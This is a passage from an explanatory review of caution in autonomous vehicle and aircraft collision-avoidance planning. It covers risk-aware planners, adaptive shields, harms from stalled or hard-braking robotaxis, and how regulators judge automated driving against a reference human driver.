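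Zhou and colleagues ran the planner 50 times on each of 300 versions of a left turn in CARLA. Some versions were common in the training data and others were absent from it.

| Planner | Runs without a collision | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Best expected result | 96.6% | 4.95 m/s |
| Always plans for the worst case | 100% | 1.02 m/s |
| Adjusts caution, five models | 100% | 3.95 m/s |

The adjusting planner kept about 80% of the fastest planner's speed. It averaged 4.95 meters per second in cases it rated as typical and 1.57 in the others, where all the fastest planner's collisions occurred. These figures need some caution because no single division of the cases into the two groups makes the published group speeds match the overall averages.

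The planner still had collisions in 0.8% of runs with only two models and had none with 20, but its average speed with 20 fell to 3.19 meters per second. Adding models tends to lower the worst prediction, so the car becomes more careful even when the situation is no more dangerous. Even if the runs were independent, having no collisions in 15,000 of them would rule out only collision rates above about one in 5,000. Zhou and colleagues left tests on real vehicles to later work.

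A planner can also be set to a level of caution between planning for the average outcome and planning for the worst case. Ge, Schürmann and colleagues, in *Risk-aware motion planning for automated vehicle among human-driven cars*, used *conditional value-at-risk*, which averages only the worst outcomes. At a caution level of 0.9, for example, it averages the worst 10% of all outcomes.

Suppose a car can either change lanes in front of another car or wait for it to pass, at a cost of 6. If it changes lanes, there is a 90% chance that the other driver slows down (a cost of 2), a 9% chance that they hold their speed (a cost of 10), and a 1% chance that they accelerate (a cost of 100).

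| Caution level | Outcomes averaged | Cost of cutting in | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 3.7 | Cut in |
| 0.5 | Worst half | 5.4 | Cut in |
| 0.9 | Worst tenth | 19 | Wait |
| 0.99 | Worst hundredth | 100 | Wait |

With this measure, a caution level of 0.9 also gives the same answer as assuming that the model may have underestimated any outcome's probability by a factor of up to ten. In the example, the chance of acceleration rises from 1% to 10% and the chance of holding speed from 9% to 90%, which again gives an average cost of 19. The designer can therefore choose the level according to how wrong the probabilities might be. But no level protects against behavior that the model leaves out, because multiplying a probability of zero by any factor still gives zero.

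In simulations by Ge and colleagues, a car traveling at 16 meters per second started 8 meters ahead of a human-driven car in the next lane. At a caution level of 0.1, it changed lanes at once. At 0.9, it stayed in its lane for two more 4-second maneuvers to build a larger gap. In slower traffic, a car with a caution level of 0.05 signaled, held its speed for one maneuver, and then merged in front or behind depending on the other driver's reaction. At 0.95, it accelerated regardless of what the other driver did.

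Ge and colleagues set these caution levels by hand. They suggest that a low level is reasonable when another driver's gestures and movements seem friendly, but warn that the car may have to abandon its plan partway if the level is too low for the model's accuracy. The car could adjust the level itself by raising it whenever model confidence, $\beta$, falls.

### Starting cautious and relaxing

It may be safest for the machine to start cautiously and become more efficient as evidence arrives, the reverse of the order in Fisac and colleagues' example. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to prove that such a system is safe. A *shield* is software that checks each action a learned controller proposes and substitutes a fallback if the action isn't provably safe under the shield's model. An adaptive shield permits more actions as measurements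 reduce the uncertainty in that model.

One of their examples is a train whose brakes may be weaker than commanded. Suppose each measurement of braking has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters per second squared, and the shield may be wrong at most once in ten million times. After one measurement, it must allow for brakes that are 2.6 meters per second squared weaker than measured. After averaging 25 measurements, the allowance falls to 0.5, so the train can safely start braking later. Each such estimate adds to the total probability of error, which has a fixed limit. The choice of which measurements to use can't depend on their values, because the controller could then pick only the favorable ones.

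Feng and colleagues also applied the method to a simplified version of ACAS X. An intruder may be following ACAS X's advice to avoid a collision, or it may make any maneuver within its limits. The shield first prepares for the worst maneuver. If the intruder's movements show that it is following the advice, the aircraft the shield protects can climb or descend more gently.

The adaptive shield scored 6.6 on average, against 4.5 for a shield that never relaxed its restrictions and 6.7 for a controller with no shield. Neither shield allowed a crash. The unshielded controller crashed 987 times on average during training and 25 times in 10,000 time steps of testing. In this simulation, learning whether the intruder was complying recovered nearly all the efficiency lost to constant caution.

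Real pilots may not fit neatly into two kinds. Many respond late or too gently, as they did around Boston, so there might seldom be enough evidence for a shield to loosen its restrictions. Loosening them too early is more dangerous. A crew could follow the first advisory, be classed as compliant, and then switch to a conflicting instruction from air traffic control, like the one at Überlingen. The shield's proof would then no longer apply.

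### The first surprise

The usual objection to adaptive caution is that the machine becomes careful only after someone has done something unexpected, and one unexpected movement can cause a collision.

How serious this is depends on speed and distance at that moment. A walking step takes about half a second, during which the car on the example street travels 5.6 meters. The car needs another 9 meters to stop, so if a pedestrian's first sidestep takes her into its path, it must be at least about 15 meters away when the step begins. Suppose the two aircraft are meeting head-on, and the ownship needs 5 seconds to establish that the intruder isn't flying as expected and then 6 seconds to get out of the way. They must be at least 1.7 kilometers apart when the deviation starts.

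Sometimes there is no earlier behavior to learn from, as with the girl in Santa Monica. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* describes three more collisions, in 2023 and 2024, in which a bus, a delivery truck and an SUV hid the other party from a Waymo vehicle. A method that waits for evidence against its model would not have slowed the car in any of these cases.

One reply is that human drivers react late too. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) models drivers as extending their existing plan step by step while surprise accumulates:

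$$E_t = E_{t-1} + \lambda\,\epsilon_t$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is the surprise at each moment and $\lambda$ sets how quickly it adds up. When the total $E$ reaches 1, the driver makes a completely new plan. If each moment adds 0.25, this happens at the fourth. The model may describe human drivers well, but that is a poor reason to accept the same delay in an autonomous vehicle, because the delay is just as dangerous to a child who runs into the road.

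A better approach is to set the starting level of confidence according to the place. In the sidestep example, the software could start by treating both values of $\beta$ as equally likely near a school. The predicted chance of a sidestep would then be 23% instead of 6% before anyone had moved. If the person walks straight, the probability of low confidence falls below 10% after four steps, or about two seconds. The car therefore stays slow around someone who has just appeared, but loses little time once it has observed them for a while.

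The planner can also search for possible failures before they happen. Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, trained a generative model to produce sensor errors that would lead to a collision from the current traffic situation. The planner simulates the resulting paths and chooses the actions that keep the car as far as possible from the other vehicle in the worst of them. The original model needed 1,000 steps per sample, so they trained a second one that needs only one step and can run while the car is moving. In simulation, the planner had fewer collisions and fewer delays than a standard car-following controller. However, the failures came from faulty sensing and the other car followed an ordinary driving model, so a version that generated human changes of mind would be more relevant here.

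Even with these measures, the machine needs a fallback. If it always moves slowly enough to handle one surprise safely, adaptive caution only has to deal with what happens after that. But the machine still has to decide, before its confidence drops, which first surprises to prepare for, such as a person stepping off the curb or starting to sprint.

### High confidence in the wrong model

Model confidence measures how well the model explains what a person has done so far. A person can match the model's predictions perfectly and then do something else. The driver in Las Vegas crept forward as Zoox's software predicted, then stopped to let the robotaxi through. High confidence would have been justified until the driver stopped, and it would have made the car more likely to keep steering into the space it predicted would be free.

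Misreading an intention is especially dangerous in a contingency plan because the car chooses how to continue based on that reading. In the left-turn example, edging forward saved 2 seconds on average. If the software mistakes a driver who won't yield for one who will in just four out of a million such cases, and each mistake causes a collision, the expected harm cancels the saving. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* gives 95% as an illustrative threshold for treating a driver's choice as settled. Even with perfectly calibrated probabilities, a car that acted at exactly that threshold would be wrong one time in 20, so it would need to keep checking during the turn and still be able to stop.

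The models may also all be wrong at once, as in the ensemble that Sun and colleagues tested. Zhou and colleagues' planner slows down only if at least one of its models predicts trouble. Training each model on a different sample can't help if none of the data include the behavior they need to predict.

At the lowest confidence, when $\beta$ is zero, every action on the list is equally likely, but an action missing from the list still has zero probability. Fisac and colleagues' drone used a model in which a person either stood still or walked at about 1 meter per second, so its widest forecast for the next 2 seconds was a circle with a radius of 2 meters. Someone who broke into a run at 4 meters per second could be 8 meters away by then.

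Fading old evidence helps with the first of these problems. In the sidestep example, fading keeps the predicted chance of a sidestep above 4%, however long the person has walked straight. Without fading, the chance would sink to 1.8%. For actions that the model leaves out, the planner needs something that doesn't depend on the model, such as a reachable set covering the short time the car needs to stop. Beyond that time, the car can use its adjustable forecast.

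### When the machine becomes hard to predict

People near the machine are also predicting what it will do, so an abrupt switch to caution may surprise them. Braking is usually the cautious choice, but in 2022 it left the Cruise vehicle stopped in an intersection, in the path of an oncoming car.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* calls a method reactive if it switches to a fallback once the danger is clear, and proactive if it prepares for several outcomes beforehand. A reactive switch has to start from whatever position the efficient policy has reached. *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning*, an early experiment with learned policies, shows how much that starting position matters. It trained a fast policy and a slower, more careful one to cross an intersection, and a planner chose whichever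 seemed less likely to fail.

The careful policy normally approached the intersection slowly, so it had little training in taking over when the car was already in the middle of it at speed. The researchers therefore started half of its training runs from situations that the fast policy had reached. When they tested it on drivers who behaved differently from those in training, its success rate was 95.4%, compared with 88.5% without this change and 49.6% for the fast policy.

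The car could also switch too rapidly between cautious and normal driving. Suppose the car in the sidestep example becomes cautious whenever the probability of low confidence is above 50%. The probability is 74% after one sidestep, then falls to 61% and 47% as the person takes two direct steps. The car would slow down, speed up again a second later, and slow once more at the next sidestep. A pedestrian would have trouble telling whether it was yielding.

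Using two thresholds avoids most of this. If the car becomes cautious above 50% but returns to normal only below 10%, one sidestep leads to about three seconds of steady caution. Changing speed gradually also helps. So does a contingency plan, because its first move looks the same to other people whichever continuation the car later takes.

Frequent changes are harder to undo in an aircraft than in a car. A car that slows unnecessarily can speed up again, but an aircraft that reverses from a climb to a descent first has to lose its upward speed, and may pass through the intruder's altitude on the way down. If both aircraft adapt to each other, each change by one can be a deviation from what the other predicted. The coordination messages in TCAS and ACAS X prevent much of this by settling which aircraft climbs and which descends, but a drone that meets a light aircraft without such equipment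 receives no message, and the light aircraft's pilot may be reacting to the drone's last turn.

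## When does caution itself cause harm?

Stopping is the usual fallback for an autonomous car whose predictions have failed. But other people then have to react to the stopped car, which they may not expect to be there. Someone may run into it, or it may block an ambulance. People may also learn to take advantage of a car that always gives way.

### Stopping in someone's way

On November 8, 2017, a driverless shuttle in downtown Las Vegas, on its first day of carrying the public, came upon a truck backing into an alley. According to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*, the shuttle detected the truck 45 meters away and tracked it continuously. It stopped about 3 meters away, the distance its software left for any obstacle. The truck kept moving, and 11 seconds later its front tire scraped the shuttle, but nobody was hurt.

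City officials said the shuttle "did what it was supposed to do" (Fortune, 2017), and police cited the truck driver. The driver had seen the shuttle coming and assumed it would stop a reasonable distance away, so from the driver's point of view the shuttle behaved unexpectedly. The NTSB included the driver's assumption in its statement of probable cause, which is quoted in Land Line's *Safety board blames trucker, self-driving shuttle attendant for crash*.

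The attendant on board had 11 seconds to act, longer than the 8 seconds a remote pilot needs when acting alone, but could not quickly sound the horn or move the shuttle. It had no steering wheel, and the handheld controller that could do both was in a storage compartment. The attendant and passengers waved at the driver instead. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Are AI Learning Scenarios Unpredictable Enough?* argues that honking would have carried little risk, while backing away would have been harder and riskier.

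Stopping 10 meters back would have been even more cautious and would probably have left the truck enough room. The software's 3-meter rule was based on where the truck was and didn't include the space it still needed.

### Hit from behind

Reports of robotaxi crashes often describe another driver running into the back of the robotaxi, which can suggest that the cars brake too much. The share of such crashes is a poor guide, though, because it also rises when a car has fewer crashes of other kinds. Waymo publishes its count of crashes in which an airbag deployed, along with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. In late 2025 the figures included these:

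| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 241 | 12 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 57 | 34 |
| Single vehicle | 54 | 0 |

Front-to-rear crashes became the largest category even though their number fell by about 40%.

Those figures count front-to-rear crashes whether the Waymo vehicle was in front or behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the insurance institute's results described earlier, separated the two cases. Per mile, driverless Waymo vehicles rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

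Suppose that over some distance, human drivers rear-end another car 100 times and are rear-ended 100 times. Over the same distance, Waymo's vehicles would rear-end another car 9 times and be rear-ended 60 times. They would be the struck car in 87% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 50% for human drivers, even though they would be hit less often.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar result for all US robotaxi companies without using mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, robotaxis struck another vehicle 0.12 times for every time they were struck (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). The human figure is 1, and the figures from Teoh and colleagues imply about 0.15 for Waymo. Both studies rely on the same federal crash reports, so they don't independently confirm each other.

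### Waiting at a light or braking for nothing

A driver who hits a car waiting at a red light has usually made a mistake, but a driver has much less chance to avoid a car that brakes hard for no reason. Jang found that robotaxis hit from behind were stationary at impact in 52% of crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles, and concluded that the data did not show abrupt braking distorting the comparison. These figures only weakly support that conclusion, because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the car behind hits it.

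The two studies together suggest that for every 100 human-driven cars hit from behind, about 65 are stationary and 35 are moving. Over the same distance, about 31 stationary and 29 moving Waymo cars would be hit. So other drivers hit Waymo's cars about half as often as human-driven cars when the cars were stationary, but only about a fifth less often when they were moving. This split is rough because the studies cover different companies and select crashes differently. It is consistent with some unnecessary braking, but not enough to make other drivers hit Waymo's cars more often than human-driven ones.

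Robotaxis were also stationary in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles heading the same way, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles, and in 42% of crashes in which one vehicle turned into another's path, compared with 5%. Some may have braked in time to soften a collision that the other driver caused, while others may have stopped where drivers had to squeeze past, as the Las Vegas shuttle did.

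Braking hard for a false alarm can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a car traveling at 25 mph brakes at 7 meters per second squared for a pedestrian who isn't there. The driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 6 meters per second squared, and hits the first car at about 21 mph. If the first car had slowed at 3 meters per second squared, the cars would have stayed at least about 4 meters apart.

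In 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox test vehicles that had braked suddenly. In 2025, Zoox recalled 258 vehicles to correct unexpected hard braking. Motorcyclists are vulnerable in such crashes because they have no bodywork to protect them.

### When hundreds of cars ask for help at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote agent to confirm that they may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing drivers to swerve around them, according to Fortune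 (2025).

A stopped car can usually wait for a remote operator without much harm, as the section on human supervisors explained, but only while enough operators are available. Suppose 20 operators take 30 seconds over each request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait another seven and a half minutes. These numbers are invented because Waymo declined to tell a city hearing in March 2026 how many remote operators it has, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

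In a filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of a car unable to proceed without help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo notes that the count includes stops in ordinary congestion and some stops away from traffic signals that were out.

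*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance's arrival by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third delayed a transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. The hotline, the backup for a stalled car, was therefore overloaded at the same time as the remote agents. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m., but ending new trips did not help cars that were already stuck, and reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m.

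Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. The effect on crossing safety depends on how often the human agents refused requests. If they refused one in 1,000, removing 5,000 requests would allow about five crossings that an agent would have stopped. If they almost never refused, the check was delaying cars with very little safety benefit.

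In a July 2026 letter described in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency reported "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Some had blocked ambulances and firefighters, while others had driven into active emergency scenes. Making the cars stop more readily might keep more of them out of emergency scenes, but it might also make them block crews more often. Texas will require licenses and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). These plans can specify how quickly someone must answer the phone.

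### The yielding game

People may also behave differently once they know that a car will always stop. In 2018, urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball analyzed this as a game of "crosswalk chicken", in which each side wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does. Charles Fox and colleagues worked out a step-by-step version the same year.

The table gives the seconds lost by the pedestrian and then by the car. A collision again counts as a million seconds. If both wait, they lose a little extra time working out who should go.

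| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | 7 and 7 | 5 and 0 |
| Pedestrian crosses | 0 and 5 | 1 million each |

Let $q$ be the pedestrian's estimate of the probability that the car will keep going. Crossing has an expected cost of $1{,}000{,}000\,q$ seconds, and waiting costs $5q + 7(1-q)$. Crossing is the better choice if

$$1{,}000{,}000\,q < 7 - 2q$$

which means that $q$ must be below about seven in a million.

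Suppose a pedestrian considers being hit as bad as losing a million seconds. If drivers fail to stop for one pedestrian in 1,000, crossing in front of a car carries an expected loss of 1,000 seconds, so people stay at the curb. If a robotaxi fails to stop once in a million times, the expected loss is one second, and people who know this will walk out. Because the car is so safe, it no longer deters them from crossing. At the extreme, it never gets through a busy street, which is another way the freezing robot problem can arise.

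Fox and colleagues concluded that a car needs to keep some credible penalty for people who step out in front of it. No company could defend a deliberate risk of collision, but a milder penalty can work if the car uses it often enough. If a blast of the horn is as unpleasant as losing 20 seconds, the car has to sound it for just over 35% of the people who step out. The horn would also punish people who hadn't noticed the car.

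Evidence from real streets is limited. Many pedestrians crossed against a red light to test the trade-fair shuttle described in the first section, which supports the theory. In 2023, the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel showed that anyone could immobilize a robotaxi by placing a traffic cone on its hood. But curious visitors and protesters are unusual groups, so neither example shows whether commuters cross more freely once robotaxis are familiar.

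Waymo has moved away from constant yielding. In late 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had made its cars more assertive, which Waymo considered necessary on San Francisco's crowded streets. Waymo also said its blackout update would let cars cross dark intersections "more decisively".

A car can drive more assertively in two ways. It can show its intention earlier, for example by creeping forward while it can still stop almost at once. This raises the pedestrian's estimate of $q$ with little effect on the real danger. It can also accept smaller gaps and rely on people to make room, which reduces the safety margin. A passenger might describe both as confident driving, so we can't tell from press reports how much of each Waymo has adopted.

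### Alerts that pilots stop believing

An aircraft's collision avoidance system can be too cautious by alerting too often. TCAS does this in busy airspace, and pilots may learn to disobey it (see the section on optimizing). Katz and colleagues report that these nuisance alerts are hard to reduce because the system's many rules interact, and even a small change can affect collision risk in ways that are hard to predict.

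More alerts can leave pilots less safe. Suppose a system alerts in 90% of real conflicts and pilots follow 80% of its alerts, so they make the right maneuver in 72% of conflicts. Engineers then make the system more sensitive, so it alerts in 99% of conflicts, but the extra false alarms reduce compliance to 60%. Pilots now make the right maneuver in only 59% of conflicts. The change would help only if compliance stayed above about 73%.

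Doubt can also make a pilot respond late, which is sometimes worse than not responding. In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve simulated two descending airliners with ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X. When both pilots responded normally, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart vertically. When one pilot never responded, the other aircraft's system reversed its advice, and the aircraft still passed 450 feet apart. But when that pilot responded slowly, the pilot's aircraft leveled off just as its system was advising the pilot to descend again. The other aircraft had already begun to climb, resulting in a near mid-air collision.

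### Two aircraft that can't get past each other

Guidance for staying well clear can also keep an aircraft from getting where it is going, as it did in the earlier comparison of ACAS Xu with NLR's system. Stroeve, who works at NLR, the Dutch aerospace center, examined how this depends on the encounter between two drones, both flying at 110 knots. One drone's remote pilot strictly followed ACAS Xu's guidance, while the other drone had no such system and flew straight.

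When the two aircraft's courses crossed at 90 degrees and the pilot took 12 seconds to respond, the first drone turned left and right three times before it got past. This added 5.1 kilometers to its flight. An automatic response after one second reduced the detour to 3.7 kilometers. When the courses were 45 degrees apart, the drone never got past.

This happens largely because the other drone approaches from the right, so turning left to avoid it brings the two courses closer to parallel. At a 45-degree crossing, a 45-degree left turn makes them exactly parallel. The drones then fly side by side at the same speed, so the conflict returns whenever the first drone turns back. Computer scientists call this *livelock*, a state in which both sides keep changing what they are doing but neither finishes.

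At a higher speed, the first drone eventually passed in front of the other, after a detour of 10.6 kilometers. In another run, random sensor errors and pilot delays led it to turn right, toward the other drone, and pass 1.8 kilometers behind it. That detour was only 3.3 kilometers, but the two aircraft were briefly no longer well clear. A pilot who deliberately accepted that small breach would have saved several kilometers of flying.

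In these examples only one aircraft maneuvers, though Stroeve describes livelock as a risk for remotely piloted aircraft generally. The earlier NLR simulations suggest that two aircraft stay well clear of each other more often when both have ACAS Xu, but they could stay well clear and still be stuck side by side. A drone with little fuel or battery power in reserve might then have to abandon its trip. Cars can get stuck in a similar way at a four-way stop when every driver waves the others through, though they can wait there indefinitely.

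### Are these harms minor?

Many of these harms are small compared with a pedestrian's death. The Las Vegas shuttle stayed in service after its collision. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reports, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Aviation has become far safer despite nuisance alerts, though TCAS is only one of the reasons. According to Katz and colleagues, the risk of a mid-air collision for jet airliners has fallen almost a hundredfold since 1970, to about one in 650 million flight hours, or one every nine years at current traffic levels.

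A simple calculation shows when hard braking is justified. Let $p$ be the probability that there really is a pedestrian ahead whom the car would otherwise hit, $H$ the harm of hitting them, and $h$ the expected harm to the people in the car behind. Braking hard is better than carrying on if

$$p > \frac{h}{H}$$

If braking is certain to cause the rear-end crash in the earlier example, and that crash is a fiftieth as harmful as hitting the pedestrian, the car should brake whenever $p$ is above 2%. If nobody is behind, it should brake at a far lower probability. A planner that tracks the car behind can therefore be more cautious overall than one that uses the same threshold everywhere. It can also often slow gently at first, which does little harm if the alarm is false.

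The argument is much weaker for blocked roads. A 40-minute delay can kill a patient whom an ambulance could have saved, and that death would never appear in a robotaxi's crash record. A two-minute wait that is trivial for one car matters when hundreds of cars do it during a disaster. An earthquake, for example, would put far more ambulances on the road just when the cars were most likely to stall. Under UN rules on automated driving, unreasonable disruption of traffic is already a fault, as the next section explains.

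Companies hold most of the data needed to measure these harms. For every hard stop, they could publish the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle behind and whether the obstacle was real. Researchers could then simulate each event without the braking to estimate how many collisions hard stops prevented, and compare that number with the rear-end crashes they caused. To test whether people step out in front of cars more often when they expect the cars to yield, researchers could count how often this happens on the same streets before and after robotaxis become common, and compare the change with that on streets without robotaxis.

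San Francisco has asked for data on how many times autonomous cars stall, where, and for how long. Waymo voluntarily disclosed the totals for December 20 but claims confidentiality for the figures it reports to the state each quarter, so the city can't check whether Waymo's cars tend to stall near fire stations.

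## How is a driverless car's response judged and approved?

Regulators have to judge cars that brake too late as well as cars that stall in front of an ambulance. In both cases, they usually compare the car with a competent and careful human driver, who is sober, attentive and law-abiding but has ordinary human reflexes. If such a driver would have avoided a collision, the automated driving system (ADS) should have avoided it too. To apply this test, engineers model that person as a reference driver with a defined reaction time and braking force.

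### A reaction time written into a regulation

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains an early model of this kind. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h (81 mph) on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. These systems must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An annex gives guidance on which collisions are preventable, based on how the reference driver would cope when another vehicle cuts in, suddenly leaves the lane ahead, or brakes hard.

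For a cut-in, the model assumes that cars normally wander up to 37.5 centimeters from the center of their lane. Once another car drifts further than that, the reference driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the risk and 0.75 seconds more to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g, or 7.6 meters per second squared. At 60 km/h (37 mph), the top speed in the original version of the regulation, the car travels 16.7 meters each second. Before braking begins, it covers

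$$16.7 \times (0.4 + 0.75) \approx 19 \text{ meters}$$

It travels another 9.5 meters while the brakes build up force and 13.6 under full braking, so it needs about 42 meters to stop.

A cut-in usually requires less room because the other car is moving too. If the other car is doing 40 km/h, the gap shrinks by 5.6 meters each second. It shrinks by 6.4 meters before the reference driver brakes and by another 3.6 meters before the speeds match. A collision is preventable if the gap is more than about 10 meters when the other car passes the 37.5-centimeter mark. With a gap of 8 meters, the reference driver would hit the other car at a speed difference of about 18 km/h, so that collision counts as unpreventable under the model. An automated system that started braking after half a second would need only 6.4 meters and would avoid it. The regulation covers such cases by separately requiring the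 system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.

The annex also offers a second reference driver, who anticipates trouble. This driver becomes concerned when the other car is moving sideways toward the automated car and

$$\frac{d_{\text{side}}}{u_{\text{side}}} < \frac{d_{\text{ahead}} + L_1 + L_2}{\Delta u} + 0.1$$

The left side is the time until the two cars would touch sideways, given the distance between them and the other car's sideways speed. The right side is a tenth of a second plus the time the faster car needs to get completely past the slower one, where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the cars' lengths and $\Delta u$ is their difference in speed. If the driver can't get past in time, they compare the gap ahead with two distances, a longer one that is enough for comfortable braking and a shorter one that is enough only for hard braking. As the gap shrinks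 from the longer distance to the shorter one, the driver brakes harder. The formulas for the two distances closely resemble the one for following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

The two driver models can lead to different verdicts on the same event. Suppose the other car starts drifting sideways at half a meter per second when the gap is about 12 meters, and passes the 37.5-centimeter mark 0.75 seconds later, when the gap is 8 meters. If the cars are 1.5 meters apart sideways when the drift starts and each is 5 meters long, the left side of the test is 3 seconds and the right side is 4.1, so the second driver is already concerned. With a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, this driver starts braking just as the first one begins to perceive a risk, and avoids the collision. The regulation allows guidance from either model, so a manufacturer could use the first to call this collision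 unpreventable, and a critic could use the second, from the same annex, to call it preventable.

### Waymo's reference driver

Neither of these drivers is much use on a city street, because the regulation covers only roads without pedestrians. Waymo therefore built its own reference driver, called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It represents a driver who never drives drunk or looks at a phone, and whose response time varies with the situation. The researchers fitted the model to recordings of crashes and near-crashes, in which human drivers responded sooner when a surprise was abrupt and later when the evidence built up slowly.

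In 2022, Waymo researchers put NIEON and Waymo's software of the time into simulated reconstructions of 16 situations from fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona. In each situation, both had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, and the software reduced it by 93%.

The difference in avoided collisions, 12 against 10, is too small to rank the two reliably. The sample also included only fatal crashes, so it left out the occasions when an ordinary driver responded well. Waymo has since replaced that software, and the study is now most useful as an illustration of the method. It did show that an attentive human can be a demanding benchmark, since NIEON prevented most of these crashes without faster-than-human reflexes.

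### What 14 mph leaves out

Waymo used a similar comparison after the Santa Monica crash, in which its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 before hitting a child who came out from behind an SUV. The company said that, according to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo does not appear to have published the calculation.

The 14 mph figure is plausible as a claim about reflexes. At the constant deceleration of 8 meters per second squared assumed earlier, a car that hits at 14 mph has braked for 1.2 meters, compared with 3.2 for the Waymo vehicle, so the human would have started braking about a quarter of a second later. That delay is fairly generous to the human. The first driver in Regulation 157 needs 1.15 seconds to begin braking, and would have hit the girl at the full 17 mph unless Waymo's car took more than 0.7 seconds to begin.

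But in this comparison, the human driver approaches at the same speed as the robotaxi. The next table keeps the quarter-second difference but changes the approach speed, assuming the car is the same distance away when the girl appears.

| Speed before braking | Impact speed with Waymo's response | Impact speed a quarter-second later |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 12 mph | 18 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
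| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | 6 mph |
| 11 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

A human driver with slower reflexes would have hit the child at about the same speed as the Waymo vehicle did if approaching at 13 mph, and would not have hit her if approaching at 11 mph. So whether the robotaxi did better than a careful driver depends on how fast a careful driver would have been going. A model of reactions can't determine that speed, because it covers only what happens once the child appears.

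In its defect investigation, NHTSA is asking whether the car was cautious enough before that moment. The answer doesn't depend on whether Waymo's 14 mph figure is correct.

Researchers could help by recording how fast people drive past queues of cars near schools at drop-off time and comparing those speeds with the robotaxi's. If the average were 22 mph, the robotaxi would look cautious. But most of the human drivers would have been going too fast to stop for a hidden child, so the average would not show what a careful driver does. Someone still has to decide how much delay is acceptable. Driving at 13 mph instead of 17 adds about four seconds over 100 meters.

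Rules can require a car to anticipate what other road users will do without testing whether it does. Regulation 157 calls for "anticipatory behaviour" toward other road users, and gives pedestrians and vehicles cutting in as examples. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) welcomed a similar duty in a draft of the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, but objected that the assessment did not explicitly cover it. If anticipation isn't assessed, a car could pass every test by reacting quickly, even if it approached too fast.

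### Two UN rules and a structured argument

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle standards adopted two rules for automated driving, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185. They apply to systems that do all the driving, including on city streets. The rules are largely the same but belong to different treaties because some countries approve vehicles before sale, while others, such as the United States, let manufacturers certify their own. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports support from Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US.

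Both rules use the competent and careful human driver as their general standard, but neither defines that driver solely by a reaction time. A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting explained that the rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and monitoring once the cars are in use. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports this explanation in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

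A safety management system is the procedures a company uses to find and control risks, from early design until the last car is taken out of service. Internal and external auditors check it periodically. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for its intended use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft global regulation, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity".

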